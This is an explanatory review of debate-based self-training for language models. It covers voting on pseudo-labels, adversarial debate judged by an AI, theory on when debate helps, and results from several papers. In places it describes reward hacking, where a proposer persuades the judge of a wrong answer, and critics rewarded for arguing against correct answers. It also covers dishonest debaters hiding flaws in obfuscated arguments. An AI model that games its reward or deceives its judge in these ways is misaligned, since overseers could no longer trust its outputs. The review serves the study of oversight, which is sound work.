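# Self-improvement of language models through debate without human feedback: the evidence that it works and scales

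## What the method is, and where people still enter

Debate training is a way of improving a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Copies of the model argue over a question, and the outcome determines how training adjusts the model. Developers have long relied on human feedback for this. People rate, compare or correct a model's outputs, and training moves the model towards what they preferred. Human feedback is slow and expensive, but the more serious limit is that outputs eventually become too long or difficult for people to assess. Debate training replaces human feedback with something the models produce themselves.

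Debate takes two main forms. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote, and the winning answer counts as correct. In adversarial debate, players with opposed rewards try to convince a judge, which in recent work is another language model, and the judge's verdict determines the rewards.

### One question, both ways

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows three answers that a model gave to a word problem. The problem asks how much a family spends if it orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, then tips 20% of the total. The food comes to $90 and the tip to $18, so the correct answer is $108. Two of the model's answers reach $108. The other leaves out the appetizer, adds 20% to the $80 of entrees, and reaches $96.

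Multi-agent debate starts from those three answers. Each copy receives the other two solutions, with an instruction to consider them and answer again. The copy that wrote $96 may add the missing appetizer and change its answer to $108. It may also keep its answer, or its solution may lead another copy to switch to $96. After the last round, the copies vote. If two of the three choose $108, that answer becomes a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct because the models settled on it, although nobody has checked it. If two copies had left out the appetizer, the pseudo-label would be $96, and the later steps would run the same way.

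In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) at Meta tried four ways to use the vote to train the model. Three copies of the model each give an answer and revise it once. The system then sorts the final solutions by whether they agree with the majority answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate chosen texts, which here are the solutions that reached $108. It does not use the $96 solution.

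Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one marked better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Each $108 solution forms a pair with the $96 solution, so the model also learns from the losing argument. KTO, a related method, uses the same two groups of solutions without pairing them, which helps when the majority group is much larger.

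GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, so the model in training (the policy) produces responses, receives a number for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. For example, if the debate's answer is $108, a response might receive a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise. If six out of eight responses match, the average is 0.75, so each of the six scores +0.25 and each of the other two scores −0.75.

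A question on which all responses agree therefore provides very little training signal under DPO or GRPO. DPO has no dissenting solution to pair with a majority one, and under GRPO every response earns exactly the average reward. The signal comes from questions the model still answers inconsistently, which are also those where its majority answer is least trustworthy.

*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a slightly more detailed reward: 2 points for matching the consensus, half a point for following the required layout, and up to half a point for brevity. The updated model then replaces its predecessor in the next batch of debates. Each cycle of debating, training and replacing the debater is an iteration. The hope is that better debaters will produce better pseudo-labels, which will in turn produce better debaters.

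Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used adversarial debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and the same restaurant bill shows how it works. Suppose a proposer writes a solution that ends in $96. A critic sees the solution and argues that the total leaves out the appetizer. A judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. The judge is a smaller model that stays fixed during training. Kenton and colleagues sample its verdict eight times. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If two of the eight verdicts accept $96, the proposer gets 0.25 and the critic 0.75. A single model plays both parts under different prompts and learns from both. Each player can reason at length in text that the judge and the opponent don't see. In a longer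 version of the game, the proposer can rebut the critique before the verdict.

When the proposer correctly answers $108, the critic still gets a reward only if the judge rejects the solution, so it has an incentive to find fault with a correct answer. The designers intend this. In a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie because they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment.

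Adversarial debate is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward instead of a person. In the simplest form of RLAIF, the model answers, the judge scores the answer, and training uses that score as the reward. Adversarial debate adds an opponent to this setup.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no judge. It sets the reward by checking the response against a known answer or a test. If the correct answer is $108, a response of $108 gets a reward of 1 and a response of $96 gets 0. Debate experiments mostly use RLVR as an approximate upper bound on how much the same model could have improved if the reward were always right about the final answer.

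Reward hacking can occur when the reward signal contains errors. The model exploits those errors to gain reward, while the performance the developers wanted stalls or falls. A proposer hacks its reward if it learns to present the wrong answer, $96, so authoritatively that the judge accepts it. Flattering the user and bragging are more familiar examples. Voting has no judge to persuade, but copies of the model that all make the same mistake still receive full reward for agreeing.

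### Where the idea came from

Debate as a training method began with human judges. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two agents against each other, with a human judge picking the one that gave the most true, useful information. They wanted to address the problem that a person may be unable to tell whether an answer is right, even with an explanation.

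Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange narrows to one small claim that a person can settle, so the judge does not have to survey all the arguments for and against every destination. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question for any given setting, though they also offer a formal analogy to support it.

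People don't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. They argue that this model can be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and that developers can test it by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate. This reduces the amount of human feedback needed, but the reward still comes from human judgments. The DeepMind experiments instead use an existing model as the judge, which follows written instructions and was not trained to predict human verdicts on these debates. The claim that the method works without human feedback rests on this change.

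The voting form comes from a separate line of work. Huang and colleagues had a model with 540 billion parameters generate 32 solutions to each training question, then fine-tuned it on all the solutions that reached the most common final answer. The model produced each solution without seeing the others, so this was self-training by majority vote, not yet debate. Huang and colleagues note that the most common answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". The method relies on that answer being right more often when more of the 32 solutions agree, a tendency they checked on grade-school maths problems. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, with the majority answer recomputed from the current model as training proceeds. The reward target therefore changes with the model, whereas Samanta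 and colleagues use debate to fix the pseudo-labels before training.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) added a step in which copies of a model discuss their answers before settling on a result. One debate printed in the paper is about the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy first answers 225 and the other 595, so a vote at that point would have tied. After reading the other copy's working, the first copy corrects its count of the rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another round, it reaches the correct answer, 595.

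Du and colleagues ran debates on an existing ChatGPT model and evaluated the answers, without training anything. Debate takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and in discussing this they note that its output could serve as training data, "distilled back to self-improve the original base model". Distilling means training one copy of the model to produce in a single pass the answer that the group reached by debating. This training could go wrong because, as they also report, debates usually converged but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the copies then affirmed with confidence.

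### What "without human feedback" leaves in place

Claims about self-improvement often conflate training without human feedback, without correct answers, and without any human input. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no human ratings, but it does need an answer key. The original debate proposal by Irving and colleagues uses many human verdicts but no answer key. Both current forms of debate training use neither human ratings nor an answer key in the reward, but they still rely on people elsewhere.

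| Human input | Does training on a debate's vote still need it? | Does training before an AI judge still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and preferences | No, the vote replaces them | No, the judge's verdict replaces them |
| Correct answers in the reward | No | No |
| Questions | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts, debate rules, reward formula | Yes | Yes, and the balance between players needs extra care |
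| Earlier human-feedback training | Yes, through the starting model | Yes, above all through the judge |
| Labelled data for choosing settings and stopping points | In practice, yes | In practice, yes |

The change in the first row really does reduce human work, and the reduction grows with the length of the task. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words and word fragments, too many for any rater to read at the speed reinforcement learning requires.

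The reward also needs no ground-truth labels (the second row), meaning known correct answers from any source, because neither the vote nor the judge uses them. Even so, the questions in these experiments come from collections where such labels exist. Samanta and colleagues train on 1,500 questions from each of several standard datasets, Srivastava and colleagues use public benchmarks in maths, science and common sense, and Kenton and colleagues use a private set of problems in the style of a well-known American mathematics competition. People chose those problems to be clear, solvable and suitably difficult, with one right answer each. A model that had to find its own questions would lose that help. Huang and colleagues took a first step in that direction by showing their model several existing human questions in random order, letting it continue with new ones, and keeping those on which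 its answers strongly agreed.

Writing the prompts and rules takes more human judgement than the phrase "self-improvement" suggests. Srivastava and colleagues began with the debate prompt of Du and colleagues and got little from it. Reading the transcripts by hand, they found copies of the model abandoning a correct answer for a confident wrong one, or siding with whichever explanation was longer. They wrote new instructions that require each copy to say why its own answer could be wrong and name a flaw in the reasoning of two peers, and let it change its answer only if it adds a new step of reasoning. For adversarial debate, Kenton and colleagues had to cap the critic's length at 150 words or fewer, after early runs in which a long-winded critic won almost every time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe future training in which people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise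 the protocol instead of evaluating outputs. This takes much less work per answer but still relies on human judgement about what good outputs look like.

Human influence from earlier training is harder to see, and is probably the most important item on the list. Samanta and colleagues start from four instruction-tuned models, which their developers had already trained to follow requests, commonly using human preference data. That training may affect the debate itself. Du and colleagues noticed that their copies were "agreeable" and suspected that instruction tuning or human-feedback training was the cause. If they are right, past human ratings partly determine how fast the copies reach agreement, and perhaps which answer they agree on. In adversarial debate the judge matters more than the starting model, because its verdicts are the reward. Kenton and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite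 as the judge, and developers ordinarily tune publicly available models like this one on human preferences before release. Any preferences or blind spots left by that tuning pass directly into the new model's training. Only the 2022 experiment of Huang and colleagues comes close to avoiding this, since it began with a model that had only been pre-trained on text, and even there the prompts contained worked examples written by people.

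Even when the reward uses no labels, experimenters may still use them to guide training. Srivastava and colleagues stop iterating when the reward on held-out questions no longer improves. That reward comes from the consensus, so the rule could in principle work without an answer key. But they also found that their smallest models lost accuracy after the second iteration, which only labelled questions could have revealed, and they lowered the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are) to limit the loss. The DeepMind team likewise found that training without a length cap ruined accuracy by checking against known answers. Kenton and colleagues state that without such labels nobody can identify the best point to stop. A published result with no labels in the reward can therefore depend substantially on labels used to choose the settings, and a developer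 working on a problem without an answer key would not have that guidance.

### What the evidence has to show

The hard part of removing people from the reward is replacing them with something good, since even a random reward would remove them. Judging the replacement involves three questions.

A model can already supply its own training signal by voting over independent answers, as Huang and colleagues showed, so a gain from training on debates is evidence for debate only if it is larger than the gain from training on those votes. For adversarial debate, the equivalent comparison is the same judge scoring the same model without a critic.

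Results after one iteration, or from the best point in a run, can't show whether the improvement lasts. A vote or a judge that is right most of the time at the start may no longer be after thousands of training steps have pushed the model to satisfy it. Copies of the model can come to agree more often without being right more often, and a proposer can learn the judge's weaknesses faster than it learns mathematics.

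Human feedback is hardest to replace on tasks where nobody can check the answer, such as summarising a long document, open-ended research, or weighing one value against another. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to such domains the most critical of their open questions. Adversarial debate can at least be tried there, since a judge can give a verdict on anything. Voting is hard to apply because it relies on counting matching answers, and two good summaries of the same document will almost never match.

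## Why a debate might give a better training signal than the model alone

A majority vote over a model's own answers can be right more often than the individual answers, so it can serve as a training target. This result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied juries. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one 60% of the time. Three independent answers are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven answers, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy. The majority is then right 35.2% of the time with three answers and only about 2% with 101.

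Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. A vote among three samples is then correct 46% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 100 samples, the correct answer averages 40 votes and each wrong answer 15, and the chance that any wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the correct one is well below 1%. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves more generally that as votes accumulate, the probability of a correct result approaches 1 whenever the correct answer is the single most probable one, even if its probability is far below one half. The paper's bound is cautious, and in this example it applies only above 80 votes, when the vote is already almost always right.

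These figures apply to one question at a time, so a model's average accuracy may not show how voting will affect its results. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time on half its questions and 40% on the other half, with two possible answers to each. Its average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote over three answers raises that to 62.4%. With hundreds of votes, the model gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so the average falls to about 50%.

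Copies of one model also lack the separate knowledge that jurors bring to a case. Samanta and colleagues define the majority answer as the one to which the model gives the highest total probability, summed over every line of reasoning that leads to it. Taking more samples makes a vote a better estimate of that answer but doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

Training on the vote then makes the model give its most common answer much more often. In the example with four rivals, a model that was right 40% of the time can become right nearly every time, a large gain from knowledge it already had. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, training pushes it towards being wrong every time.

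### Whether discussion improves the vote

Voting can do all of this without debate. Debate gives a better pseudo-label than voting only if reading one another's answers moves the copies towards the correct answer more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues argue that, on average, it doesn't move them in either direction.

Each copy's belief is represented by a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. For example, if there are two possible answers, a copy with 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. (Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The copy draws a set of probabilities from it, then uses those to draw an answer.) In each round of debate, every copy looks at the latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's number each time that answer appears.

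Suppose three identical copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on wrong answers. On average, 1.8 of the three answer correctly, so the expected probability of a right answer after the update is (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3) = 60%, the same as before. A single debate can still change the probability, which rises to 75% if all three copies are right and falls to 37.5% if all three are wrong. Weighted by how often they occur, the gains and losses cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value a martingale.

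The theorem concerns each copy's accuracy, but in this example discussion doesn't improve the accuracy of the vote, which is 64.8% before the discussion and 64.2% after one round. After that round, all three copies have used the same three answers, so they tend to be wrong together, which makes voting less helpful.

The proof assumes that each copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it can see. This holds when the copies start out identical and all see one another, as is usual in debate training. The proof also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. Its strongest assumption is that a copy responds only to how many peers gave each answer, so a peer's careful derivation counts the same as a lucky guess.

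That assumption doesn't fit every debate. In Du and colleagues' example about the chest of gems, one copy corrected its count of the rubies after reading the other copy's working. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of five copies stayed roughly flat over successive rounds, as the theorem predicts. But it would also stay flat if reading the arguments helped on some questions and hurt about as much on others.

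Several later papers extend this model of belief. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives each copy a private critique of the debate it has just read, separate from the count of answers. If the critique adds half a point to the right answer in the example above, the expected probability of that answer becomes 5.3 / 8.5, or 62.4%, and can keep rising over later rounds. If the half point goes to the wrong answer, the expected probability of the right one is 56.5%. The theorem assumes that debate training makes the critique favour the truth, and that assumption has to be tested by experiment. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets the same upward drift by letting copies report their confidence, provided that more confident copies are more likely to be correct. It also considers more varied starting answers, which improve the initial chance of success but add no upward drift in later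 rounds.

Another line of theory treats debate as inference about an underlying concept. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses a 2025 analysis of this kind by Hu and colleagues alongside the martingale result. In that analysis, a single response that fits the true concept strongly enough raises the expected correctness of the next round. This conflicts less with the martingale result than it seems to, because that result describes copies of the model that only count answers, while Hu and colleagues describe copies that respond to the content of a good answer.

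Choi and colleagues built a bias towards the truth into debate by letting any copy of the model that reached the correct answer keep it for the remaining rounds. After five rounds, accuracy on a set of formal logic questions was 68%, compared with 50% for ordinary debate. The procedure needs the answer key, so it wouldn't work for training without labels.

Exchanging reasoning can also do harm. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that promising each model a payoff for being correct, as part of the debate prompt, did not significantly reduce how often models dropped a correct answer for an incorrect one, and in many cases increased it. Models were evidently persuaded by bad arguments even when told to care only about the truth.

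The theorem is little help in judging debate on open-ended work. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the proof does not apply to creative writing, which has no fixed list of answers to count. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and counting the groups, which extends the idea but not the proof. Lacking a proof that debate is neutral on such work is not evidence that it helps.

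The martingale argument is only about which answer wins, but a model can also train on the arguments in a debate. Samanta and colleagues claim that these arguments make debate a richer signal than a single vote, because the model can learn how debaters respond to each other's solutions. This could be true even if debate did not make the winning answer more accurate.

### Limits on any self-training

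Both kinds of vote train a model on its own outputs, so it is unclear where any improvement comes from. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a model cannot create new information by processing its own outputs. They propose that self-training works by making existing knowledge easier to use. For example, a model may be able to recognise a good response that it rarely produces.

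Sharpening shifts a model towards the responses that score highest on some measure of the model's own certainty, such as its stated confidence or its verdict on its own work. "Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" proves theorems for the simplest measure, the probability that the model gives to the complete response. Computing this probability for a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses can be intractable. Training can do much of that search in advance, so that the model later produces the response directly. Training on a vote is similar, with agreement as the measure of certainty. The main difference is that a vote combines all the solutions with the same final answer, while the theorems concern one exact text.

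The number of samples needed for training depends on coverage, meaning how often the original model already produces the desired response. A response that appears once in 100 attempts takes around 100 samples to find, and one that appears once in a million takes around a million. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples from the original model and scores the results can avoid this dependence on coverage. Reinforcement learning can sometimes do better by deliberately exploring unusual responses, though only under further assumptions about the model. Even if training fully succeeds, it yields the response to which the original model assigns the highest probability. Whether that response is correct depends on a link between certainty and truth, which the theorems assume.

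Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure that link directly in *Mind the Gap*. They have a model generate many answers, score them itself, and keep those with good scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it keeps 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Two thirds of the answers it keeps are then correct, so the gap is about 17 percentage points, and training on those answers can improve the model. If the model keeps correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however many answers it generates.

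The gap varied greatly between tasks. On factual trivia, Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% of questions correctly, but the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than completing one, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points. The gap was about zero for the smaller Qwen-2 models, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a given model to check.

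Song and colleagues repeated this process on grade-school maths with models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The models became more likely to solve a problem when given a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at all when given many. Training had removed some rare correct answers, as in the example above where the right answer had 30% of the probability. These were base models from 2023 and 2024 with short responses, so the number of rounds may differ for current systems.

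In the same experiments, two of the models improved in accuracy after the first round of self-training by more than the gap could explain. The extra gain came from learning to write the final answer in the format the test required. A debate-trained model's gain over an untrained one can include the same effect.

Song and colleagues also used one model to check another's answers. The gap grew as the checker became more capable and shrank as the model that wrote the answers became more capable, because better models make errors that are harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues use a small fixed judge to train a stronger model, so without help the judge gives a weaker signal as the stronger model improves. The critic is meant to prevent this by pointing out likely errors to the judge.

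### What a judge can decide with two debaters

Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, adversarial debate lets a judge with limited time decide any problem in the class PSPACE. The judge's time may grow only as a fixed power of the question's length, the usual standard for feasible computation. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that this class is far larger than the one such a judge could handle alone, or even with a written proof to check.

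Debate can help a judge settle claims that are too complex to check directly. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win in a board game within 50 moves. To check this alone, the judge would have to consider every reply to every move, and there are far too many. In a debate, one player takes White and the other takes Black. The players explore the possible moves, and the judge looks only at the final position of the game they play. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true.

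Debates about practical work can narrow as the holiday debate did. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe how a dispute over a proposed change to a large program narrows to the question of which version of a library is installed.

The proof requires a judge who always decides the last small claim correctly and debaters who find a winning move whenever one exists. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, the second requirement amounts to giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Real debaters lack this power, and the result can fail badly without it.

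### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail because of the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in practical debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many smaller claims. Both debaters can tell that at least one of these is wrong, but neither can tell which.

For example, a dishonest debater might claim that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but the debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. To win, the opponent has to choose a range that does contain one. That means factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time at this size. If the opponent picks the wrong range, the dishonest debater divides it again and repeats the claim.

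An opponent who guesses which claims are false will rarely expose the error. If one claim in ten is false at each level and the debate goes three levels deep, a random guesser follows the error to the end once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, training rewards the false answer. To the judge, those debates look much like ones in which an honest debater makes a sound argument, because the opponent finds nothing wrong in either case.

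One earlier solution makes the proposer write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. This protects an honest debater with limited computing power, but it loses debate's main advantage, that most of the argument never has to be written down.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover answers the question and breaks the argument into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, now only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false one. The prover then chooses one of those estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. At the last step, a person judges a claim small enough to decide directly.

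The prover earns reward by correctly predicting which way the estimator is wrong. No human verdict is available until the last step, so before then the protocol tests whether the estimator is consistent. It compares the probability the estimator gave a claim in one round with the probability implied by its estimates for the claim's parts in the next. The possible reward grows each round so that an honest prover gains more from finally exposing a lie than it lost earlier.

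Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, one of which has a hidden flaw. The estimator can report that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the argument as a whole has no chance of being correct because it needs all ten. The prover must now name an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it will usually pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. It therefore gets very little reward for defending the false answer.

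A dishonest estimator could use the same trick against a sound argument. Given a correct proof of 100 steps, it could claim that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 99% chance of being right. The honest prover could then show only that the estimate for whichever step it chose was one percentage point too low. An honest estimator would give the same estimates if the proof contained a flaw that nobody could find. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases, so it rejects both arguments.

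This is the reason for the stability condition. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion has at most a *ρ* × *ε* probability of changing whenever each supporting claim has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. The claim that most studies favour the drug can survive some errors. It has a *ρ* of 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance of overturning the majority. The 100-step proof has a *ρ* of 100 because it depends on every step, and a 1% chance of error in each could make it certain that some step is wrong.

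The theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get an expected reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against any estimator, where *d* is the depth of the debate, provided that its argument is stable and it knows the answer to every smaller claim. Soundness means that, for any prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. Against that estimator, a prover that is right 70% of the time can expect at most about 70% of the minimum. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument. If the argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true answer, but false answers still earn no reward on average.

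Together these results imply that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can. Here *ε* is now a tolerance chosen in advance. If it is 1%, the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly.

The method has demanding requirements. With a *ρ* of 4 and a depth of 3, the two conditions on the prover's arguments may each fail on no more than about 0.004% of questions, and both players must be correspondingly close to their best possible play. The bound on the estimator's computing needs also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The benefit is that a useful training signal appears after a number of debates on the order of *ρ*^*d*, compared with *q*^*d*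 for an opponent that guesses. With the figures above, this means 64 debates instead of 1,000. The method saves the most debates when *ρ* is much smaller than *q*, but the computing needs keep *q* small.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a particular debate can still reward the wrong answer. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error that came from the definition of stability. A revision dated July 2026 corrected it and added three co-authors, who had found and fixed the problem.

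### Between the theorems and a training run

Current experiments with adversarial debate, including the one by Kenton and colleagues, use much simpler games. No one in them breaks the argument into smaller claims or assigns probabilities to those claims, so neither the PSPACE theorem nor the prover-estimator guarantees apply. These theoretical results still give reasons to expect that some form of debate could help a weak judge, and they show where a simple form is likely to fail.

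Even for the full protocol, the theorems describe what happens once training reaches an equilibrium. They don't show that gradient-based training, which improves a model through many small adjustments, will reach one. The soundness proof constructs a good estimator through a series of corrections, each of which requires access to the correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure in practice. The proof establishes that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find one by other means. When Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models with the protocol in *When Debate Fails*, the players settled into degenerate strategies.

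A poorly trained estimator also makes it hard to tell whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging success by the prover's average reward, since a prover that is often wrong cannot get a high average reward against a good estimator. But it can against a bad one, so the reward is informative only if the estimator has stayed accurate during training, and developers have no simple way to check that without an answer key.

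The last gap concerns the judge. The theory defines a person's verdict on the final small claim as correct, so an AI judge can replace that person only if it is equally reliable on those claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error as an open problem, and the same problem applies to an AI judge. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge's verdict eight times, which reduces random error for the reason Condorcet gave. But a mistake the judge makes consistently will appear in most or all of the eight verdicts, and training will reward the proposer for agreeing with it.

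## Fine-tuning on debate transcripts

The simplest way to train a model on debates is to filter the responses for quality and use supervised fine-tuning on those that pass.

Vighnesh Subramaniam and colleagues developed DebateGPT, an early system of this kind, in 2023 and 2024. They summarised and filtered debates to make instruction-following data, meaning requests paired with good responses. They then trained a single model on this data to answer alone.

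Other systems use debate to produce different kinds of training data. *CoEvol* (2024) has models debate how to improve an existing response, turn the debate into advice, edit the response and judge the new version. In *Debate4MATH*, Zhang and Xiong use debate to label the steps of mathematical solutions, which is slow and expensive to do with human annotators. Their agents debate how much each step contributes to the solution, and the label depends on which side wins and how confident the judge is. The resulting dataset covers 46,000 steps.

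### Who scores the result

Requests for advice or an essay have no answer key, so a person or another model has to grade the trained model's responses. CoEvol's results come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which ordinarily use a strong language model as the grader. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (2024) uses statements from debates on 710 topics to train a model to defend whichever side of a controversy the user requests, and GPT-4 judges the outcome. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 on human preferences, so human feedback still indirectly influences the judgment of whether training without it has worked. AI graders also tend to favour longer responses, and rounds of debate and editing are likely to lengthen them, so part of a higher score may come from length.

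Questions with known answers allow a more independent test. In *ACC-Debate*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) reran DebateGPT's method on three small open models and measured accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks. They compared it with debate between models that had not been fine-tuned, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and with their own method, ACC-Debate, which trains one model to answer and another to criticise. The table shows accuracy after five rounds of debate, in per cent, averaged over the five benchmarks.

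| Training before the debate | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning baseline | 75.9 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| DebateGPT | 76.6 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| ACC-Debate, one round of training | 79.1 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| ACC-Debate, two rounds of training | 79.4 | 78.5 | 72.7 |

DebateGPT's data improved every model, by between 1.4 and 2.4 points on average. Its advantage over the fine-tuning baseline was less than one point for each model, and it scored below that baseline on five of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. These results may understate its benefit, because DebateGPT is meant to improve a model's single answer and the table measures answers after a debate. Estornell and colleagues give the same reason for why it sometimes barely beats debate between untrained models. Still, the figures don't suggest that debate data is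 far better than other fine-tuning data.

The larger gains from ACC-Debate depend on ground-truth answers, although its training uses no human ratings. At each stage of a debate, the system asks the models to respond normally, then to argue for the correct answer, then to argue for a wrong one. It estimates how likely the debate is to end correctly after each response. If arguing for the correct answer raises that chance enough, that response becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair and the normal response becomes the rejected one. If arguing for a wrong answer lowers the chance enough, the normal response is preferred and the response arguing for the wrong answer is rejected.

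Estornell and colleagues also retrained models with the method from *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*. Average accuracy fell by about one point on Llama-3, rose by about one point on Mistral and barely changed on Gemma-2. The method trains a model to argue well for an assigned side, so there is little reason to expect it to improve accuracy. Debate text can teach a model to persuade without making it more accurate, so a system that learns by imitating transcripts needs some way to identify the text that improves accuracy.

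### Learning from a stronger model

Who takes part in the debate matters as much as how the system filters it. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) had the small model Mistral 7B debate GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system checks every response against the known answer, and the models that got it right explain the others' errors. Mistral then trains on the correct solutions and on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. Its accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from 8.0% to 17.3%.

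This method is distillation from stronger models. The added ability came from three systems that could already solve many more of the problems, and the method doesn't show how those systems could improve. Most of the gain didn't require a debate. Averaged over MATH and three science subjects, Mistral's accuracy rose from 24.0% to 35.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on Claude's solutions alone, and to 38.2% with the full method. Self-improvement requires debaters that are no more capable than the model being trained, and the cleanest way to ensure this is to start them all as copies of that model.

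### One question through Multiagent Finetuning

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) meets that requirement. DebateGPT used debates to train one model, but this method trains each copy of the model separately on its own part of the debate, so the copies become different from one another.

In the earlier restaurant bill example, three copies of the base model act as generators and answer the question independently. Two reach the correct total of $108, and the third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96.

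Three more copies act as critics, one for each generator. In the second round, each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and gives an updated answer. Suppose the third critic notices the missing appetizer and switches to $108, while the other two keep their answer. The vote is then unanimous, and $108 becomes the pseudo-label.

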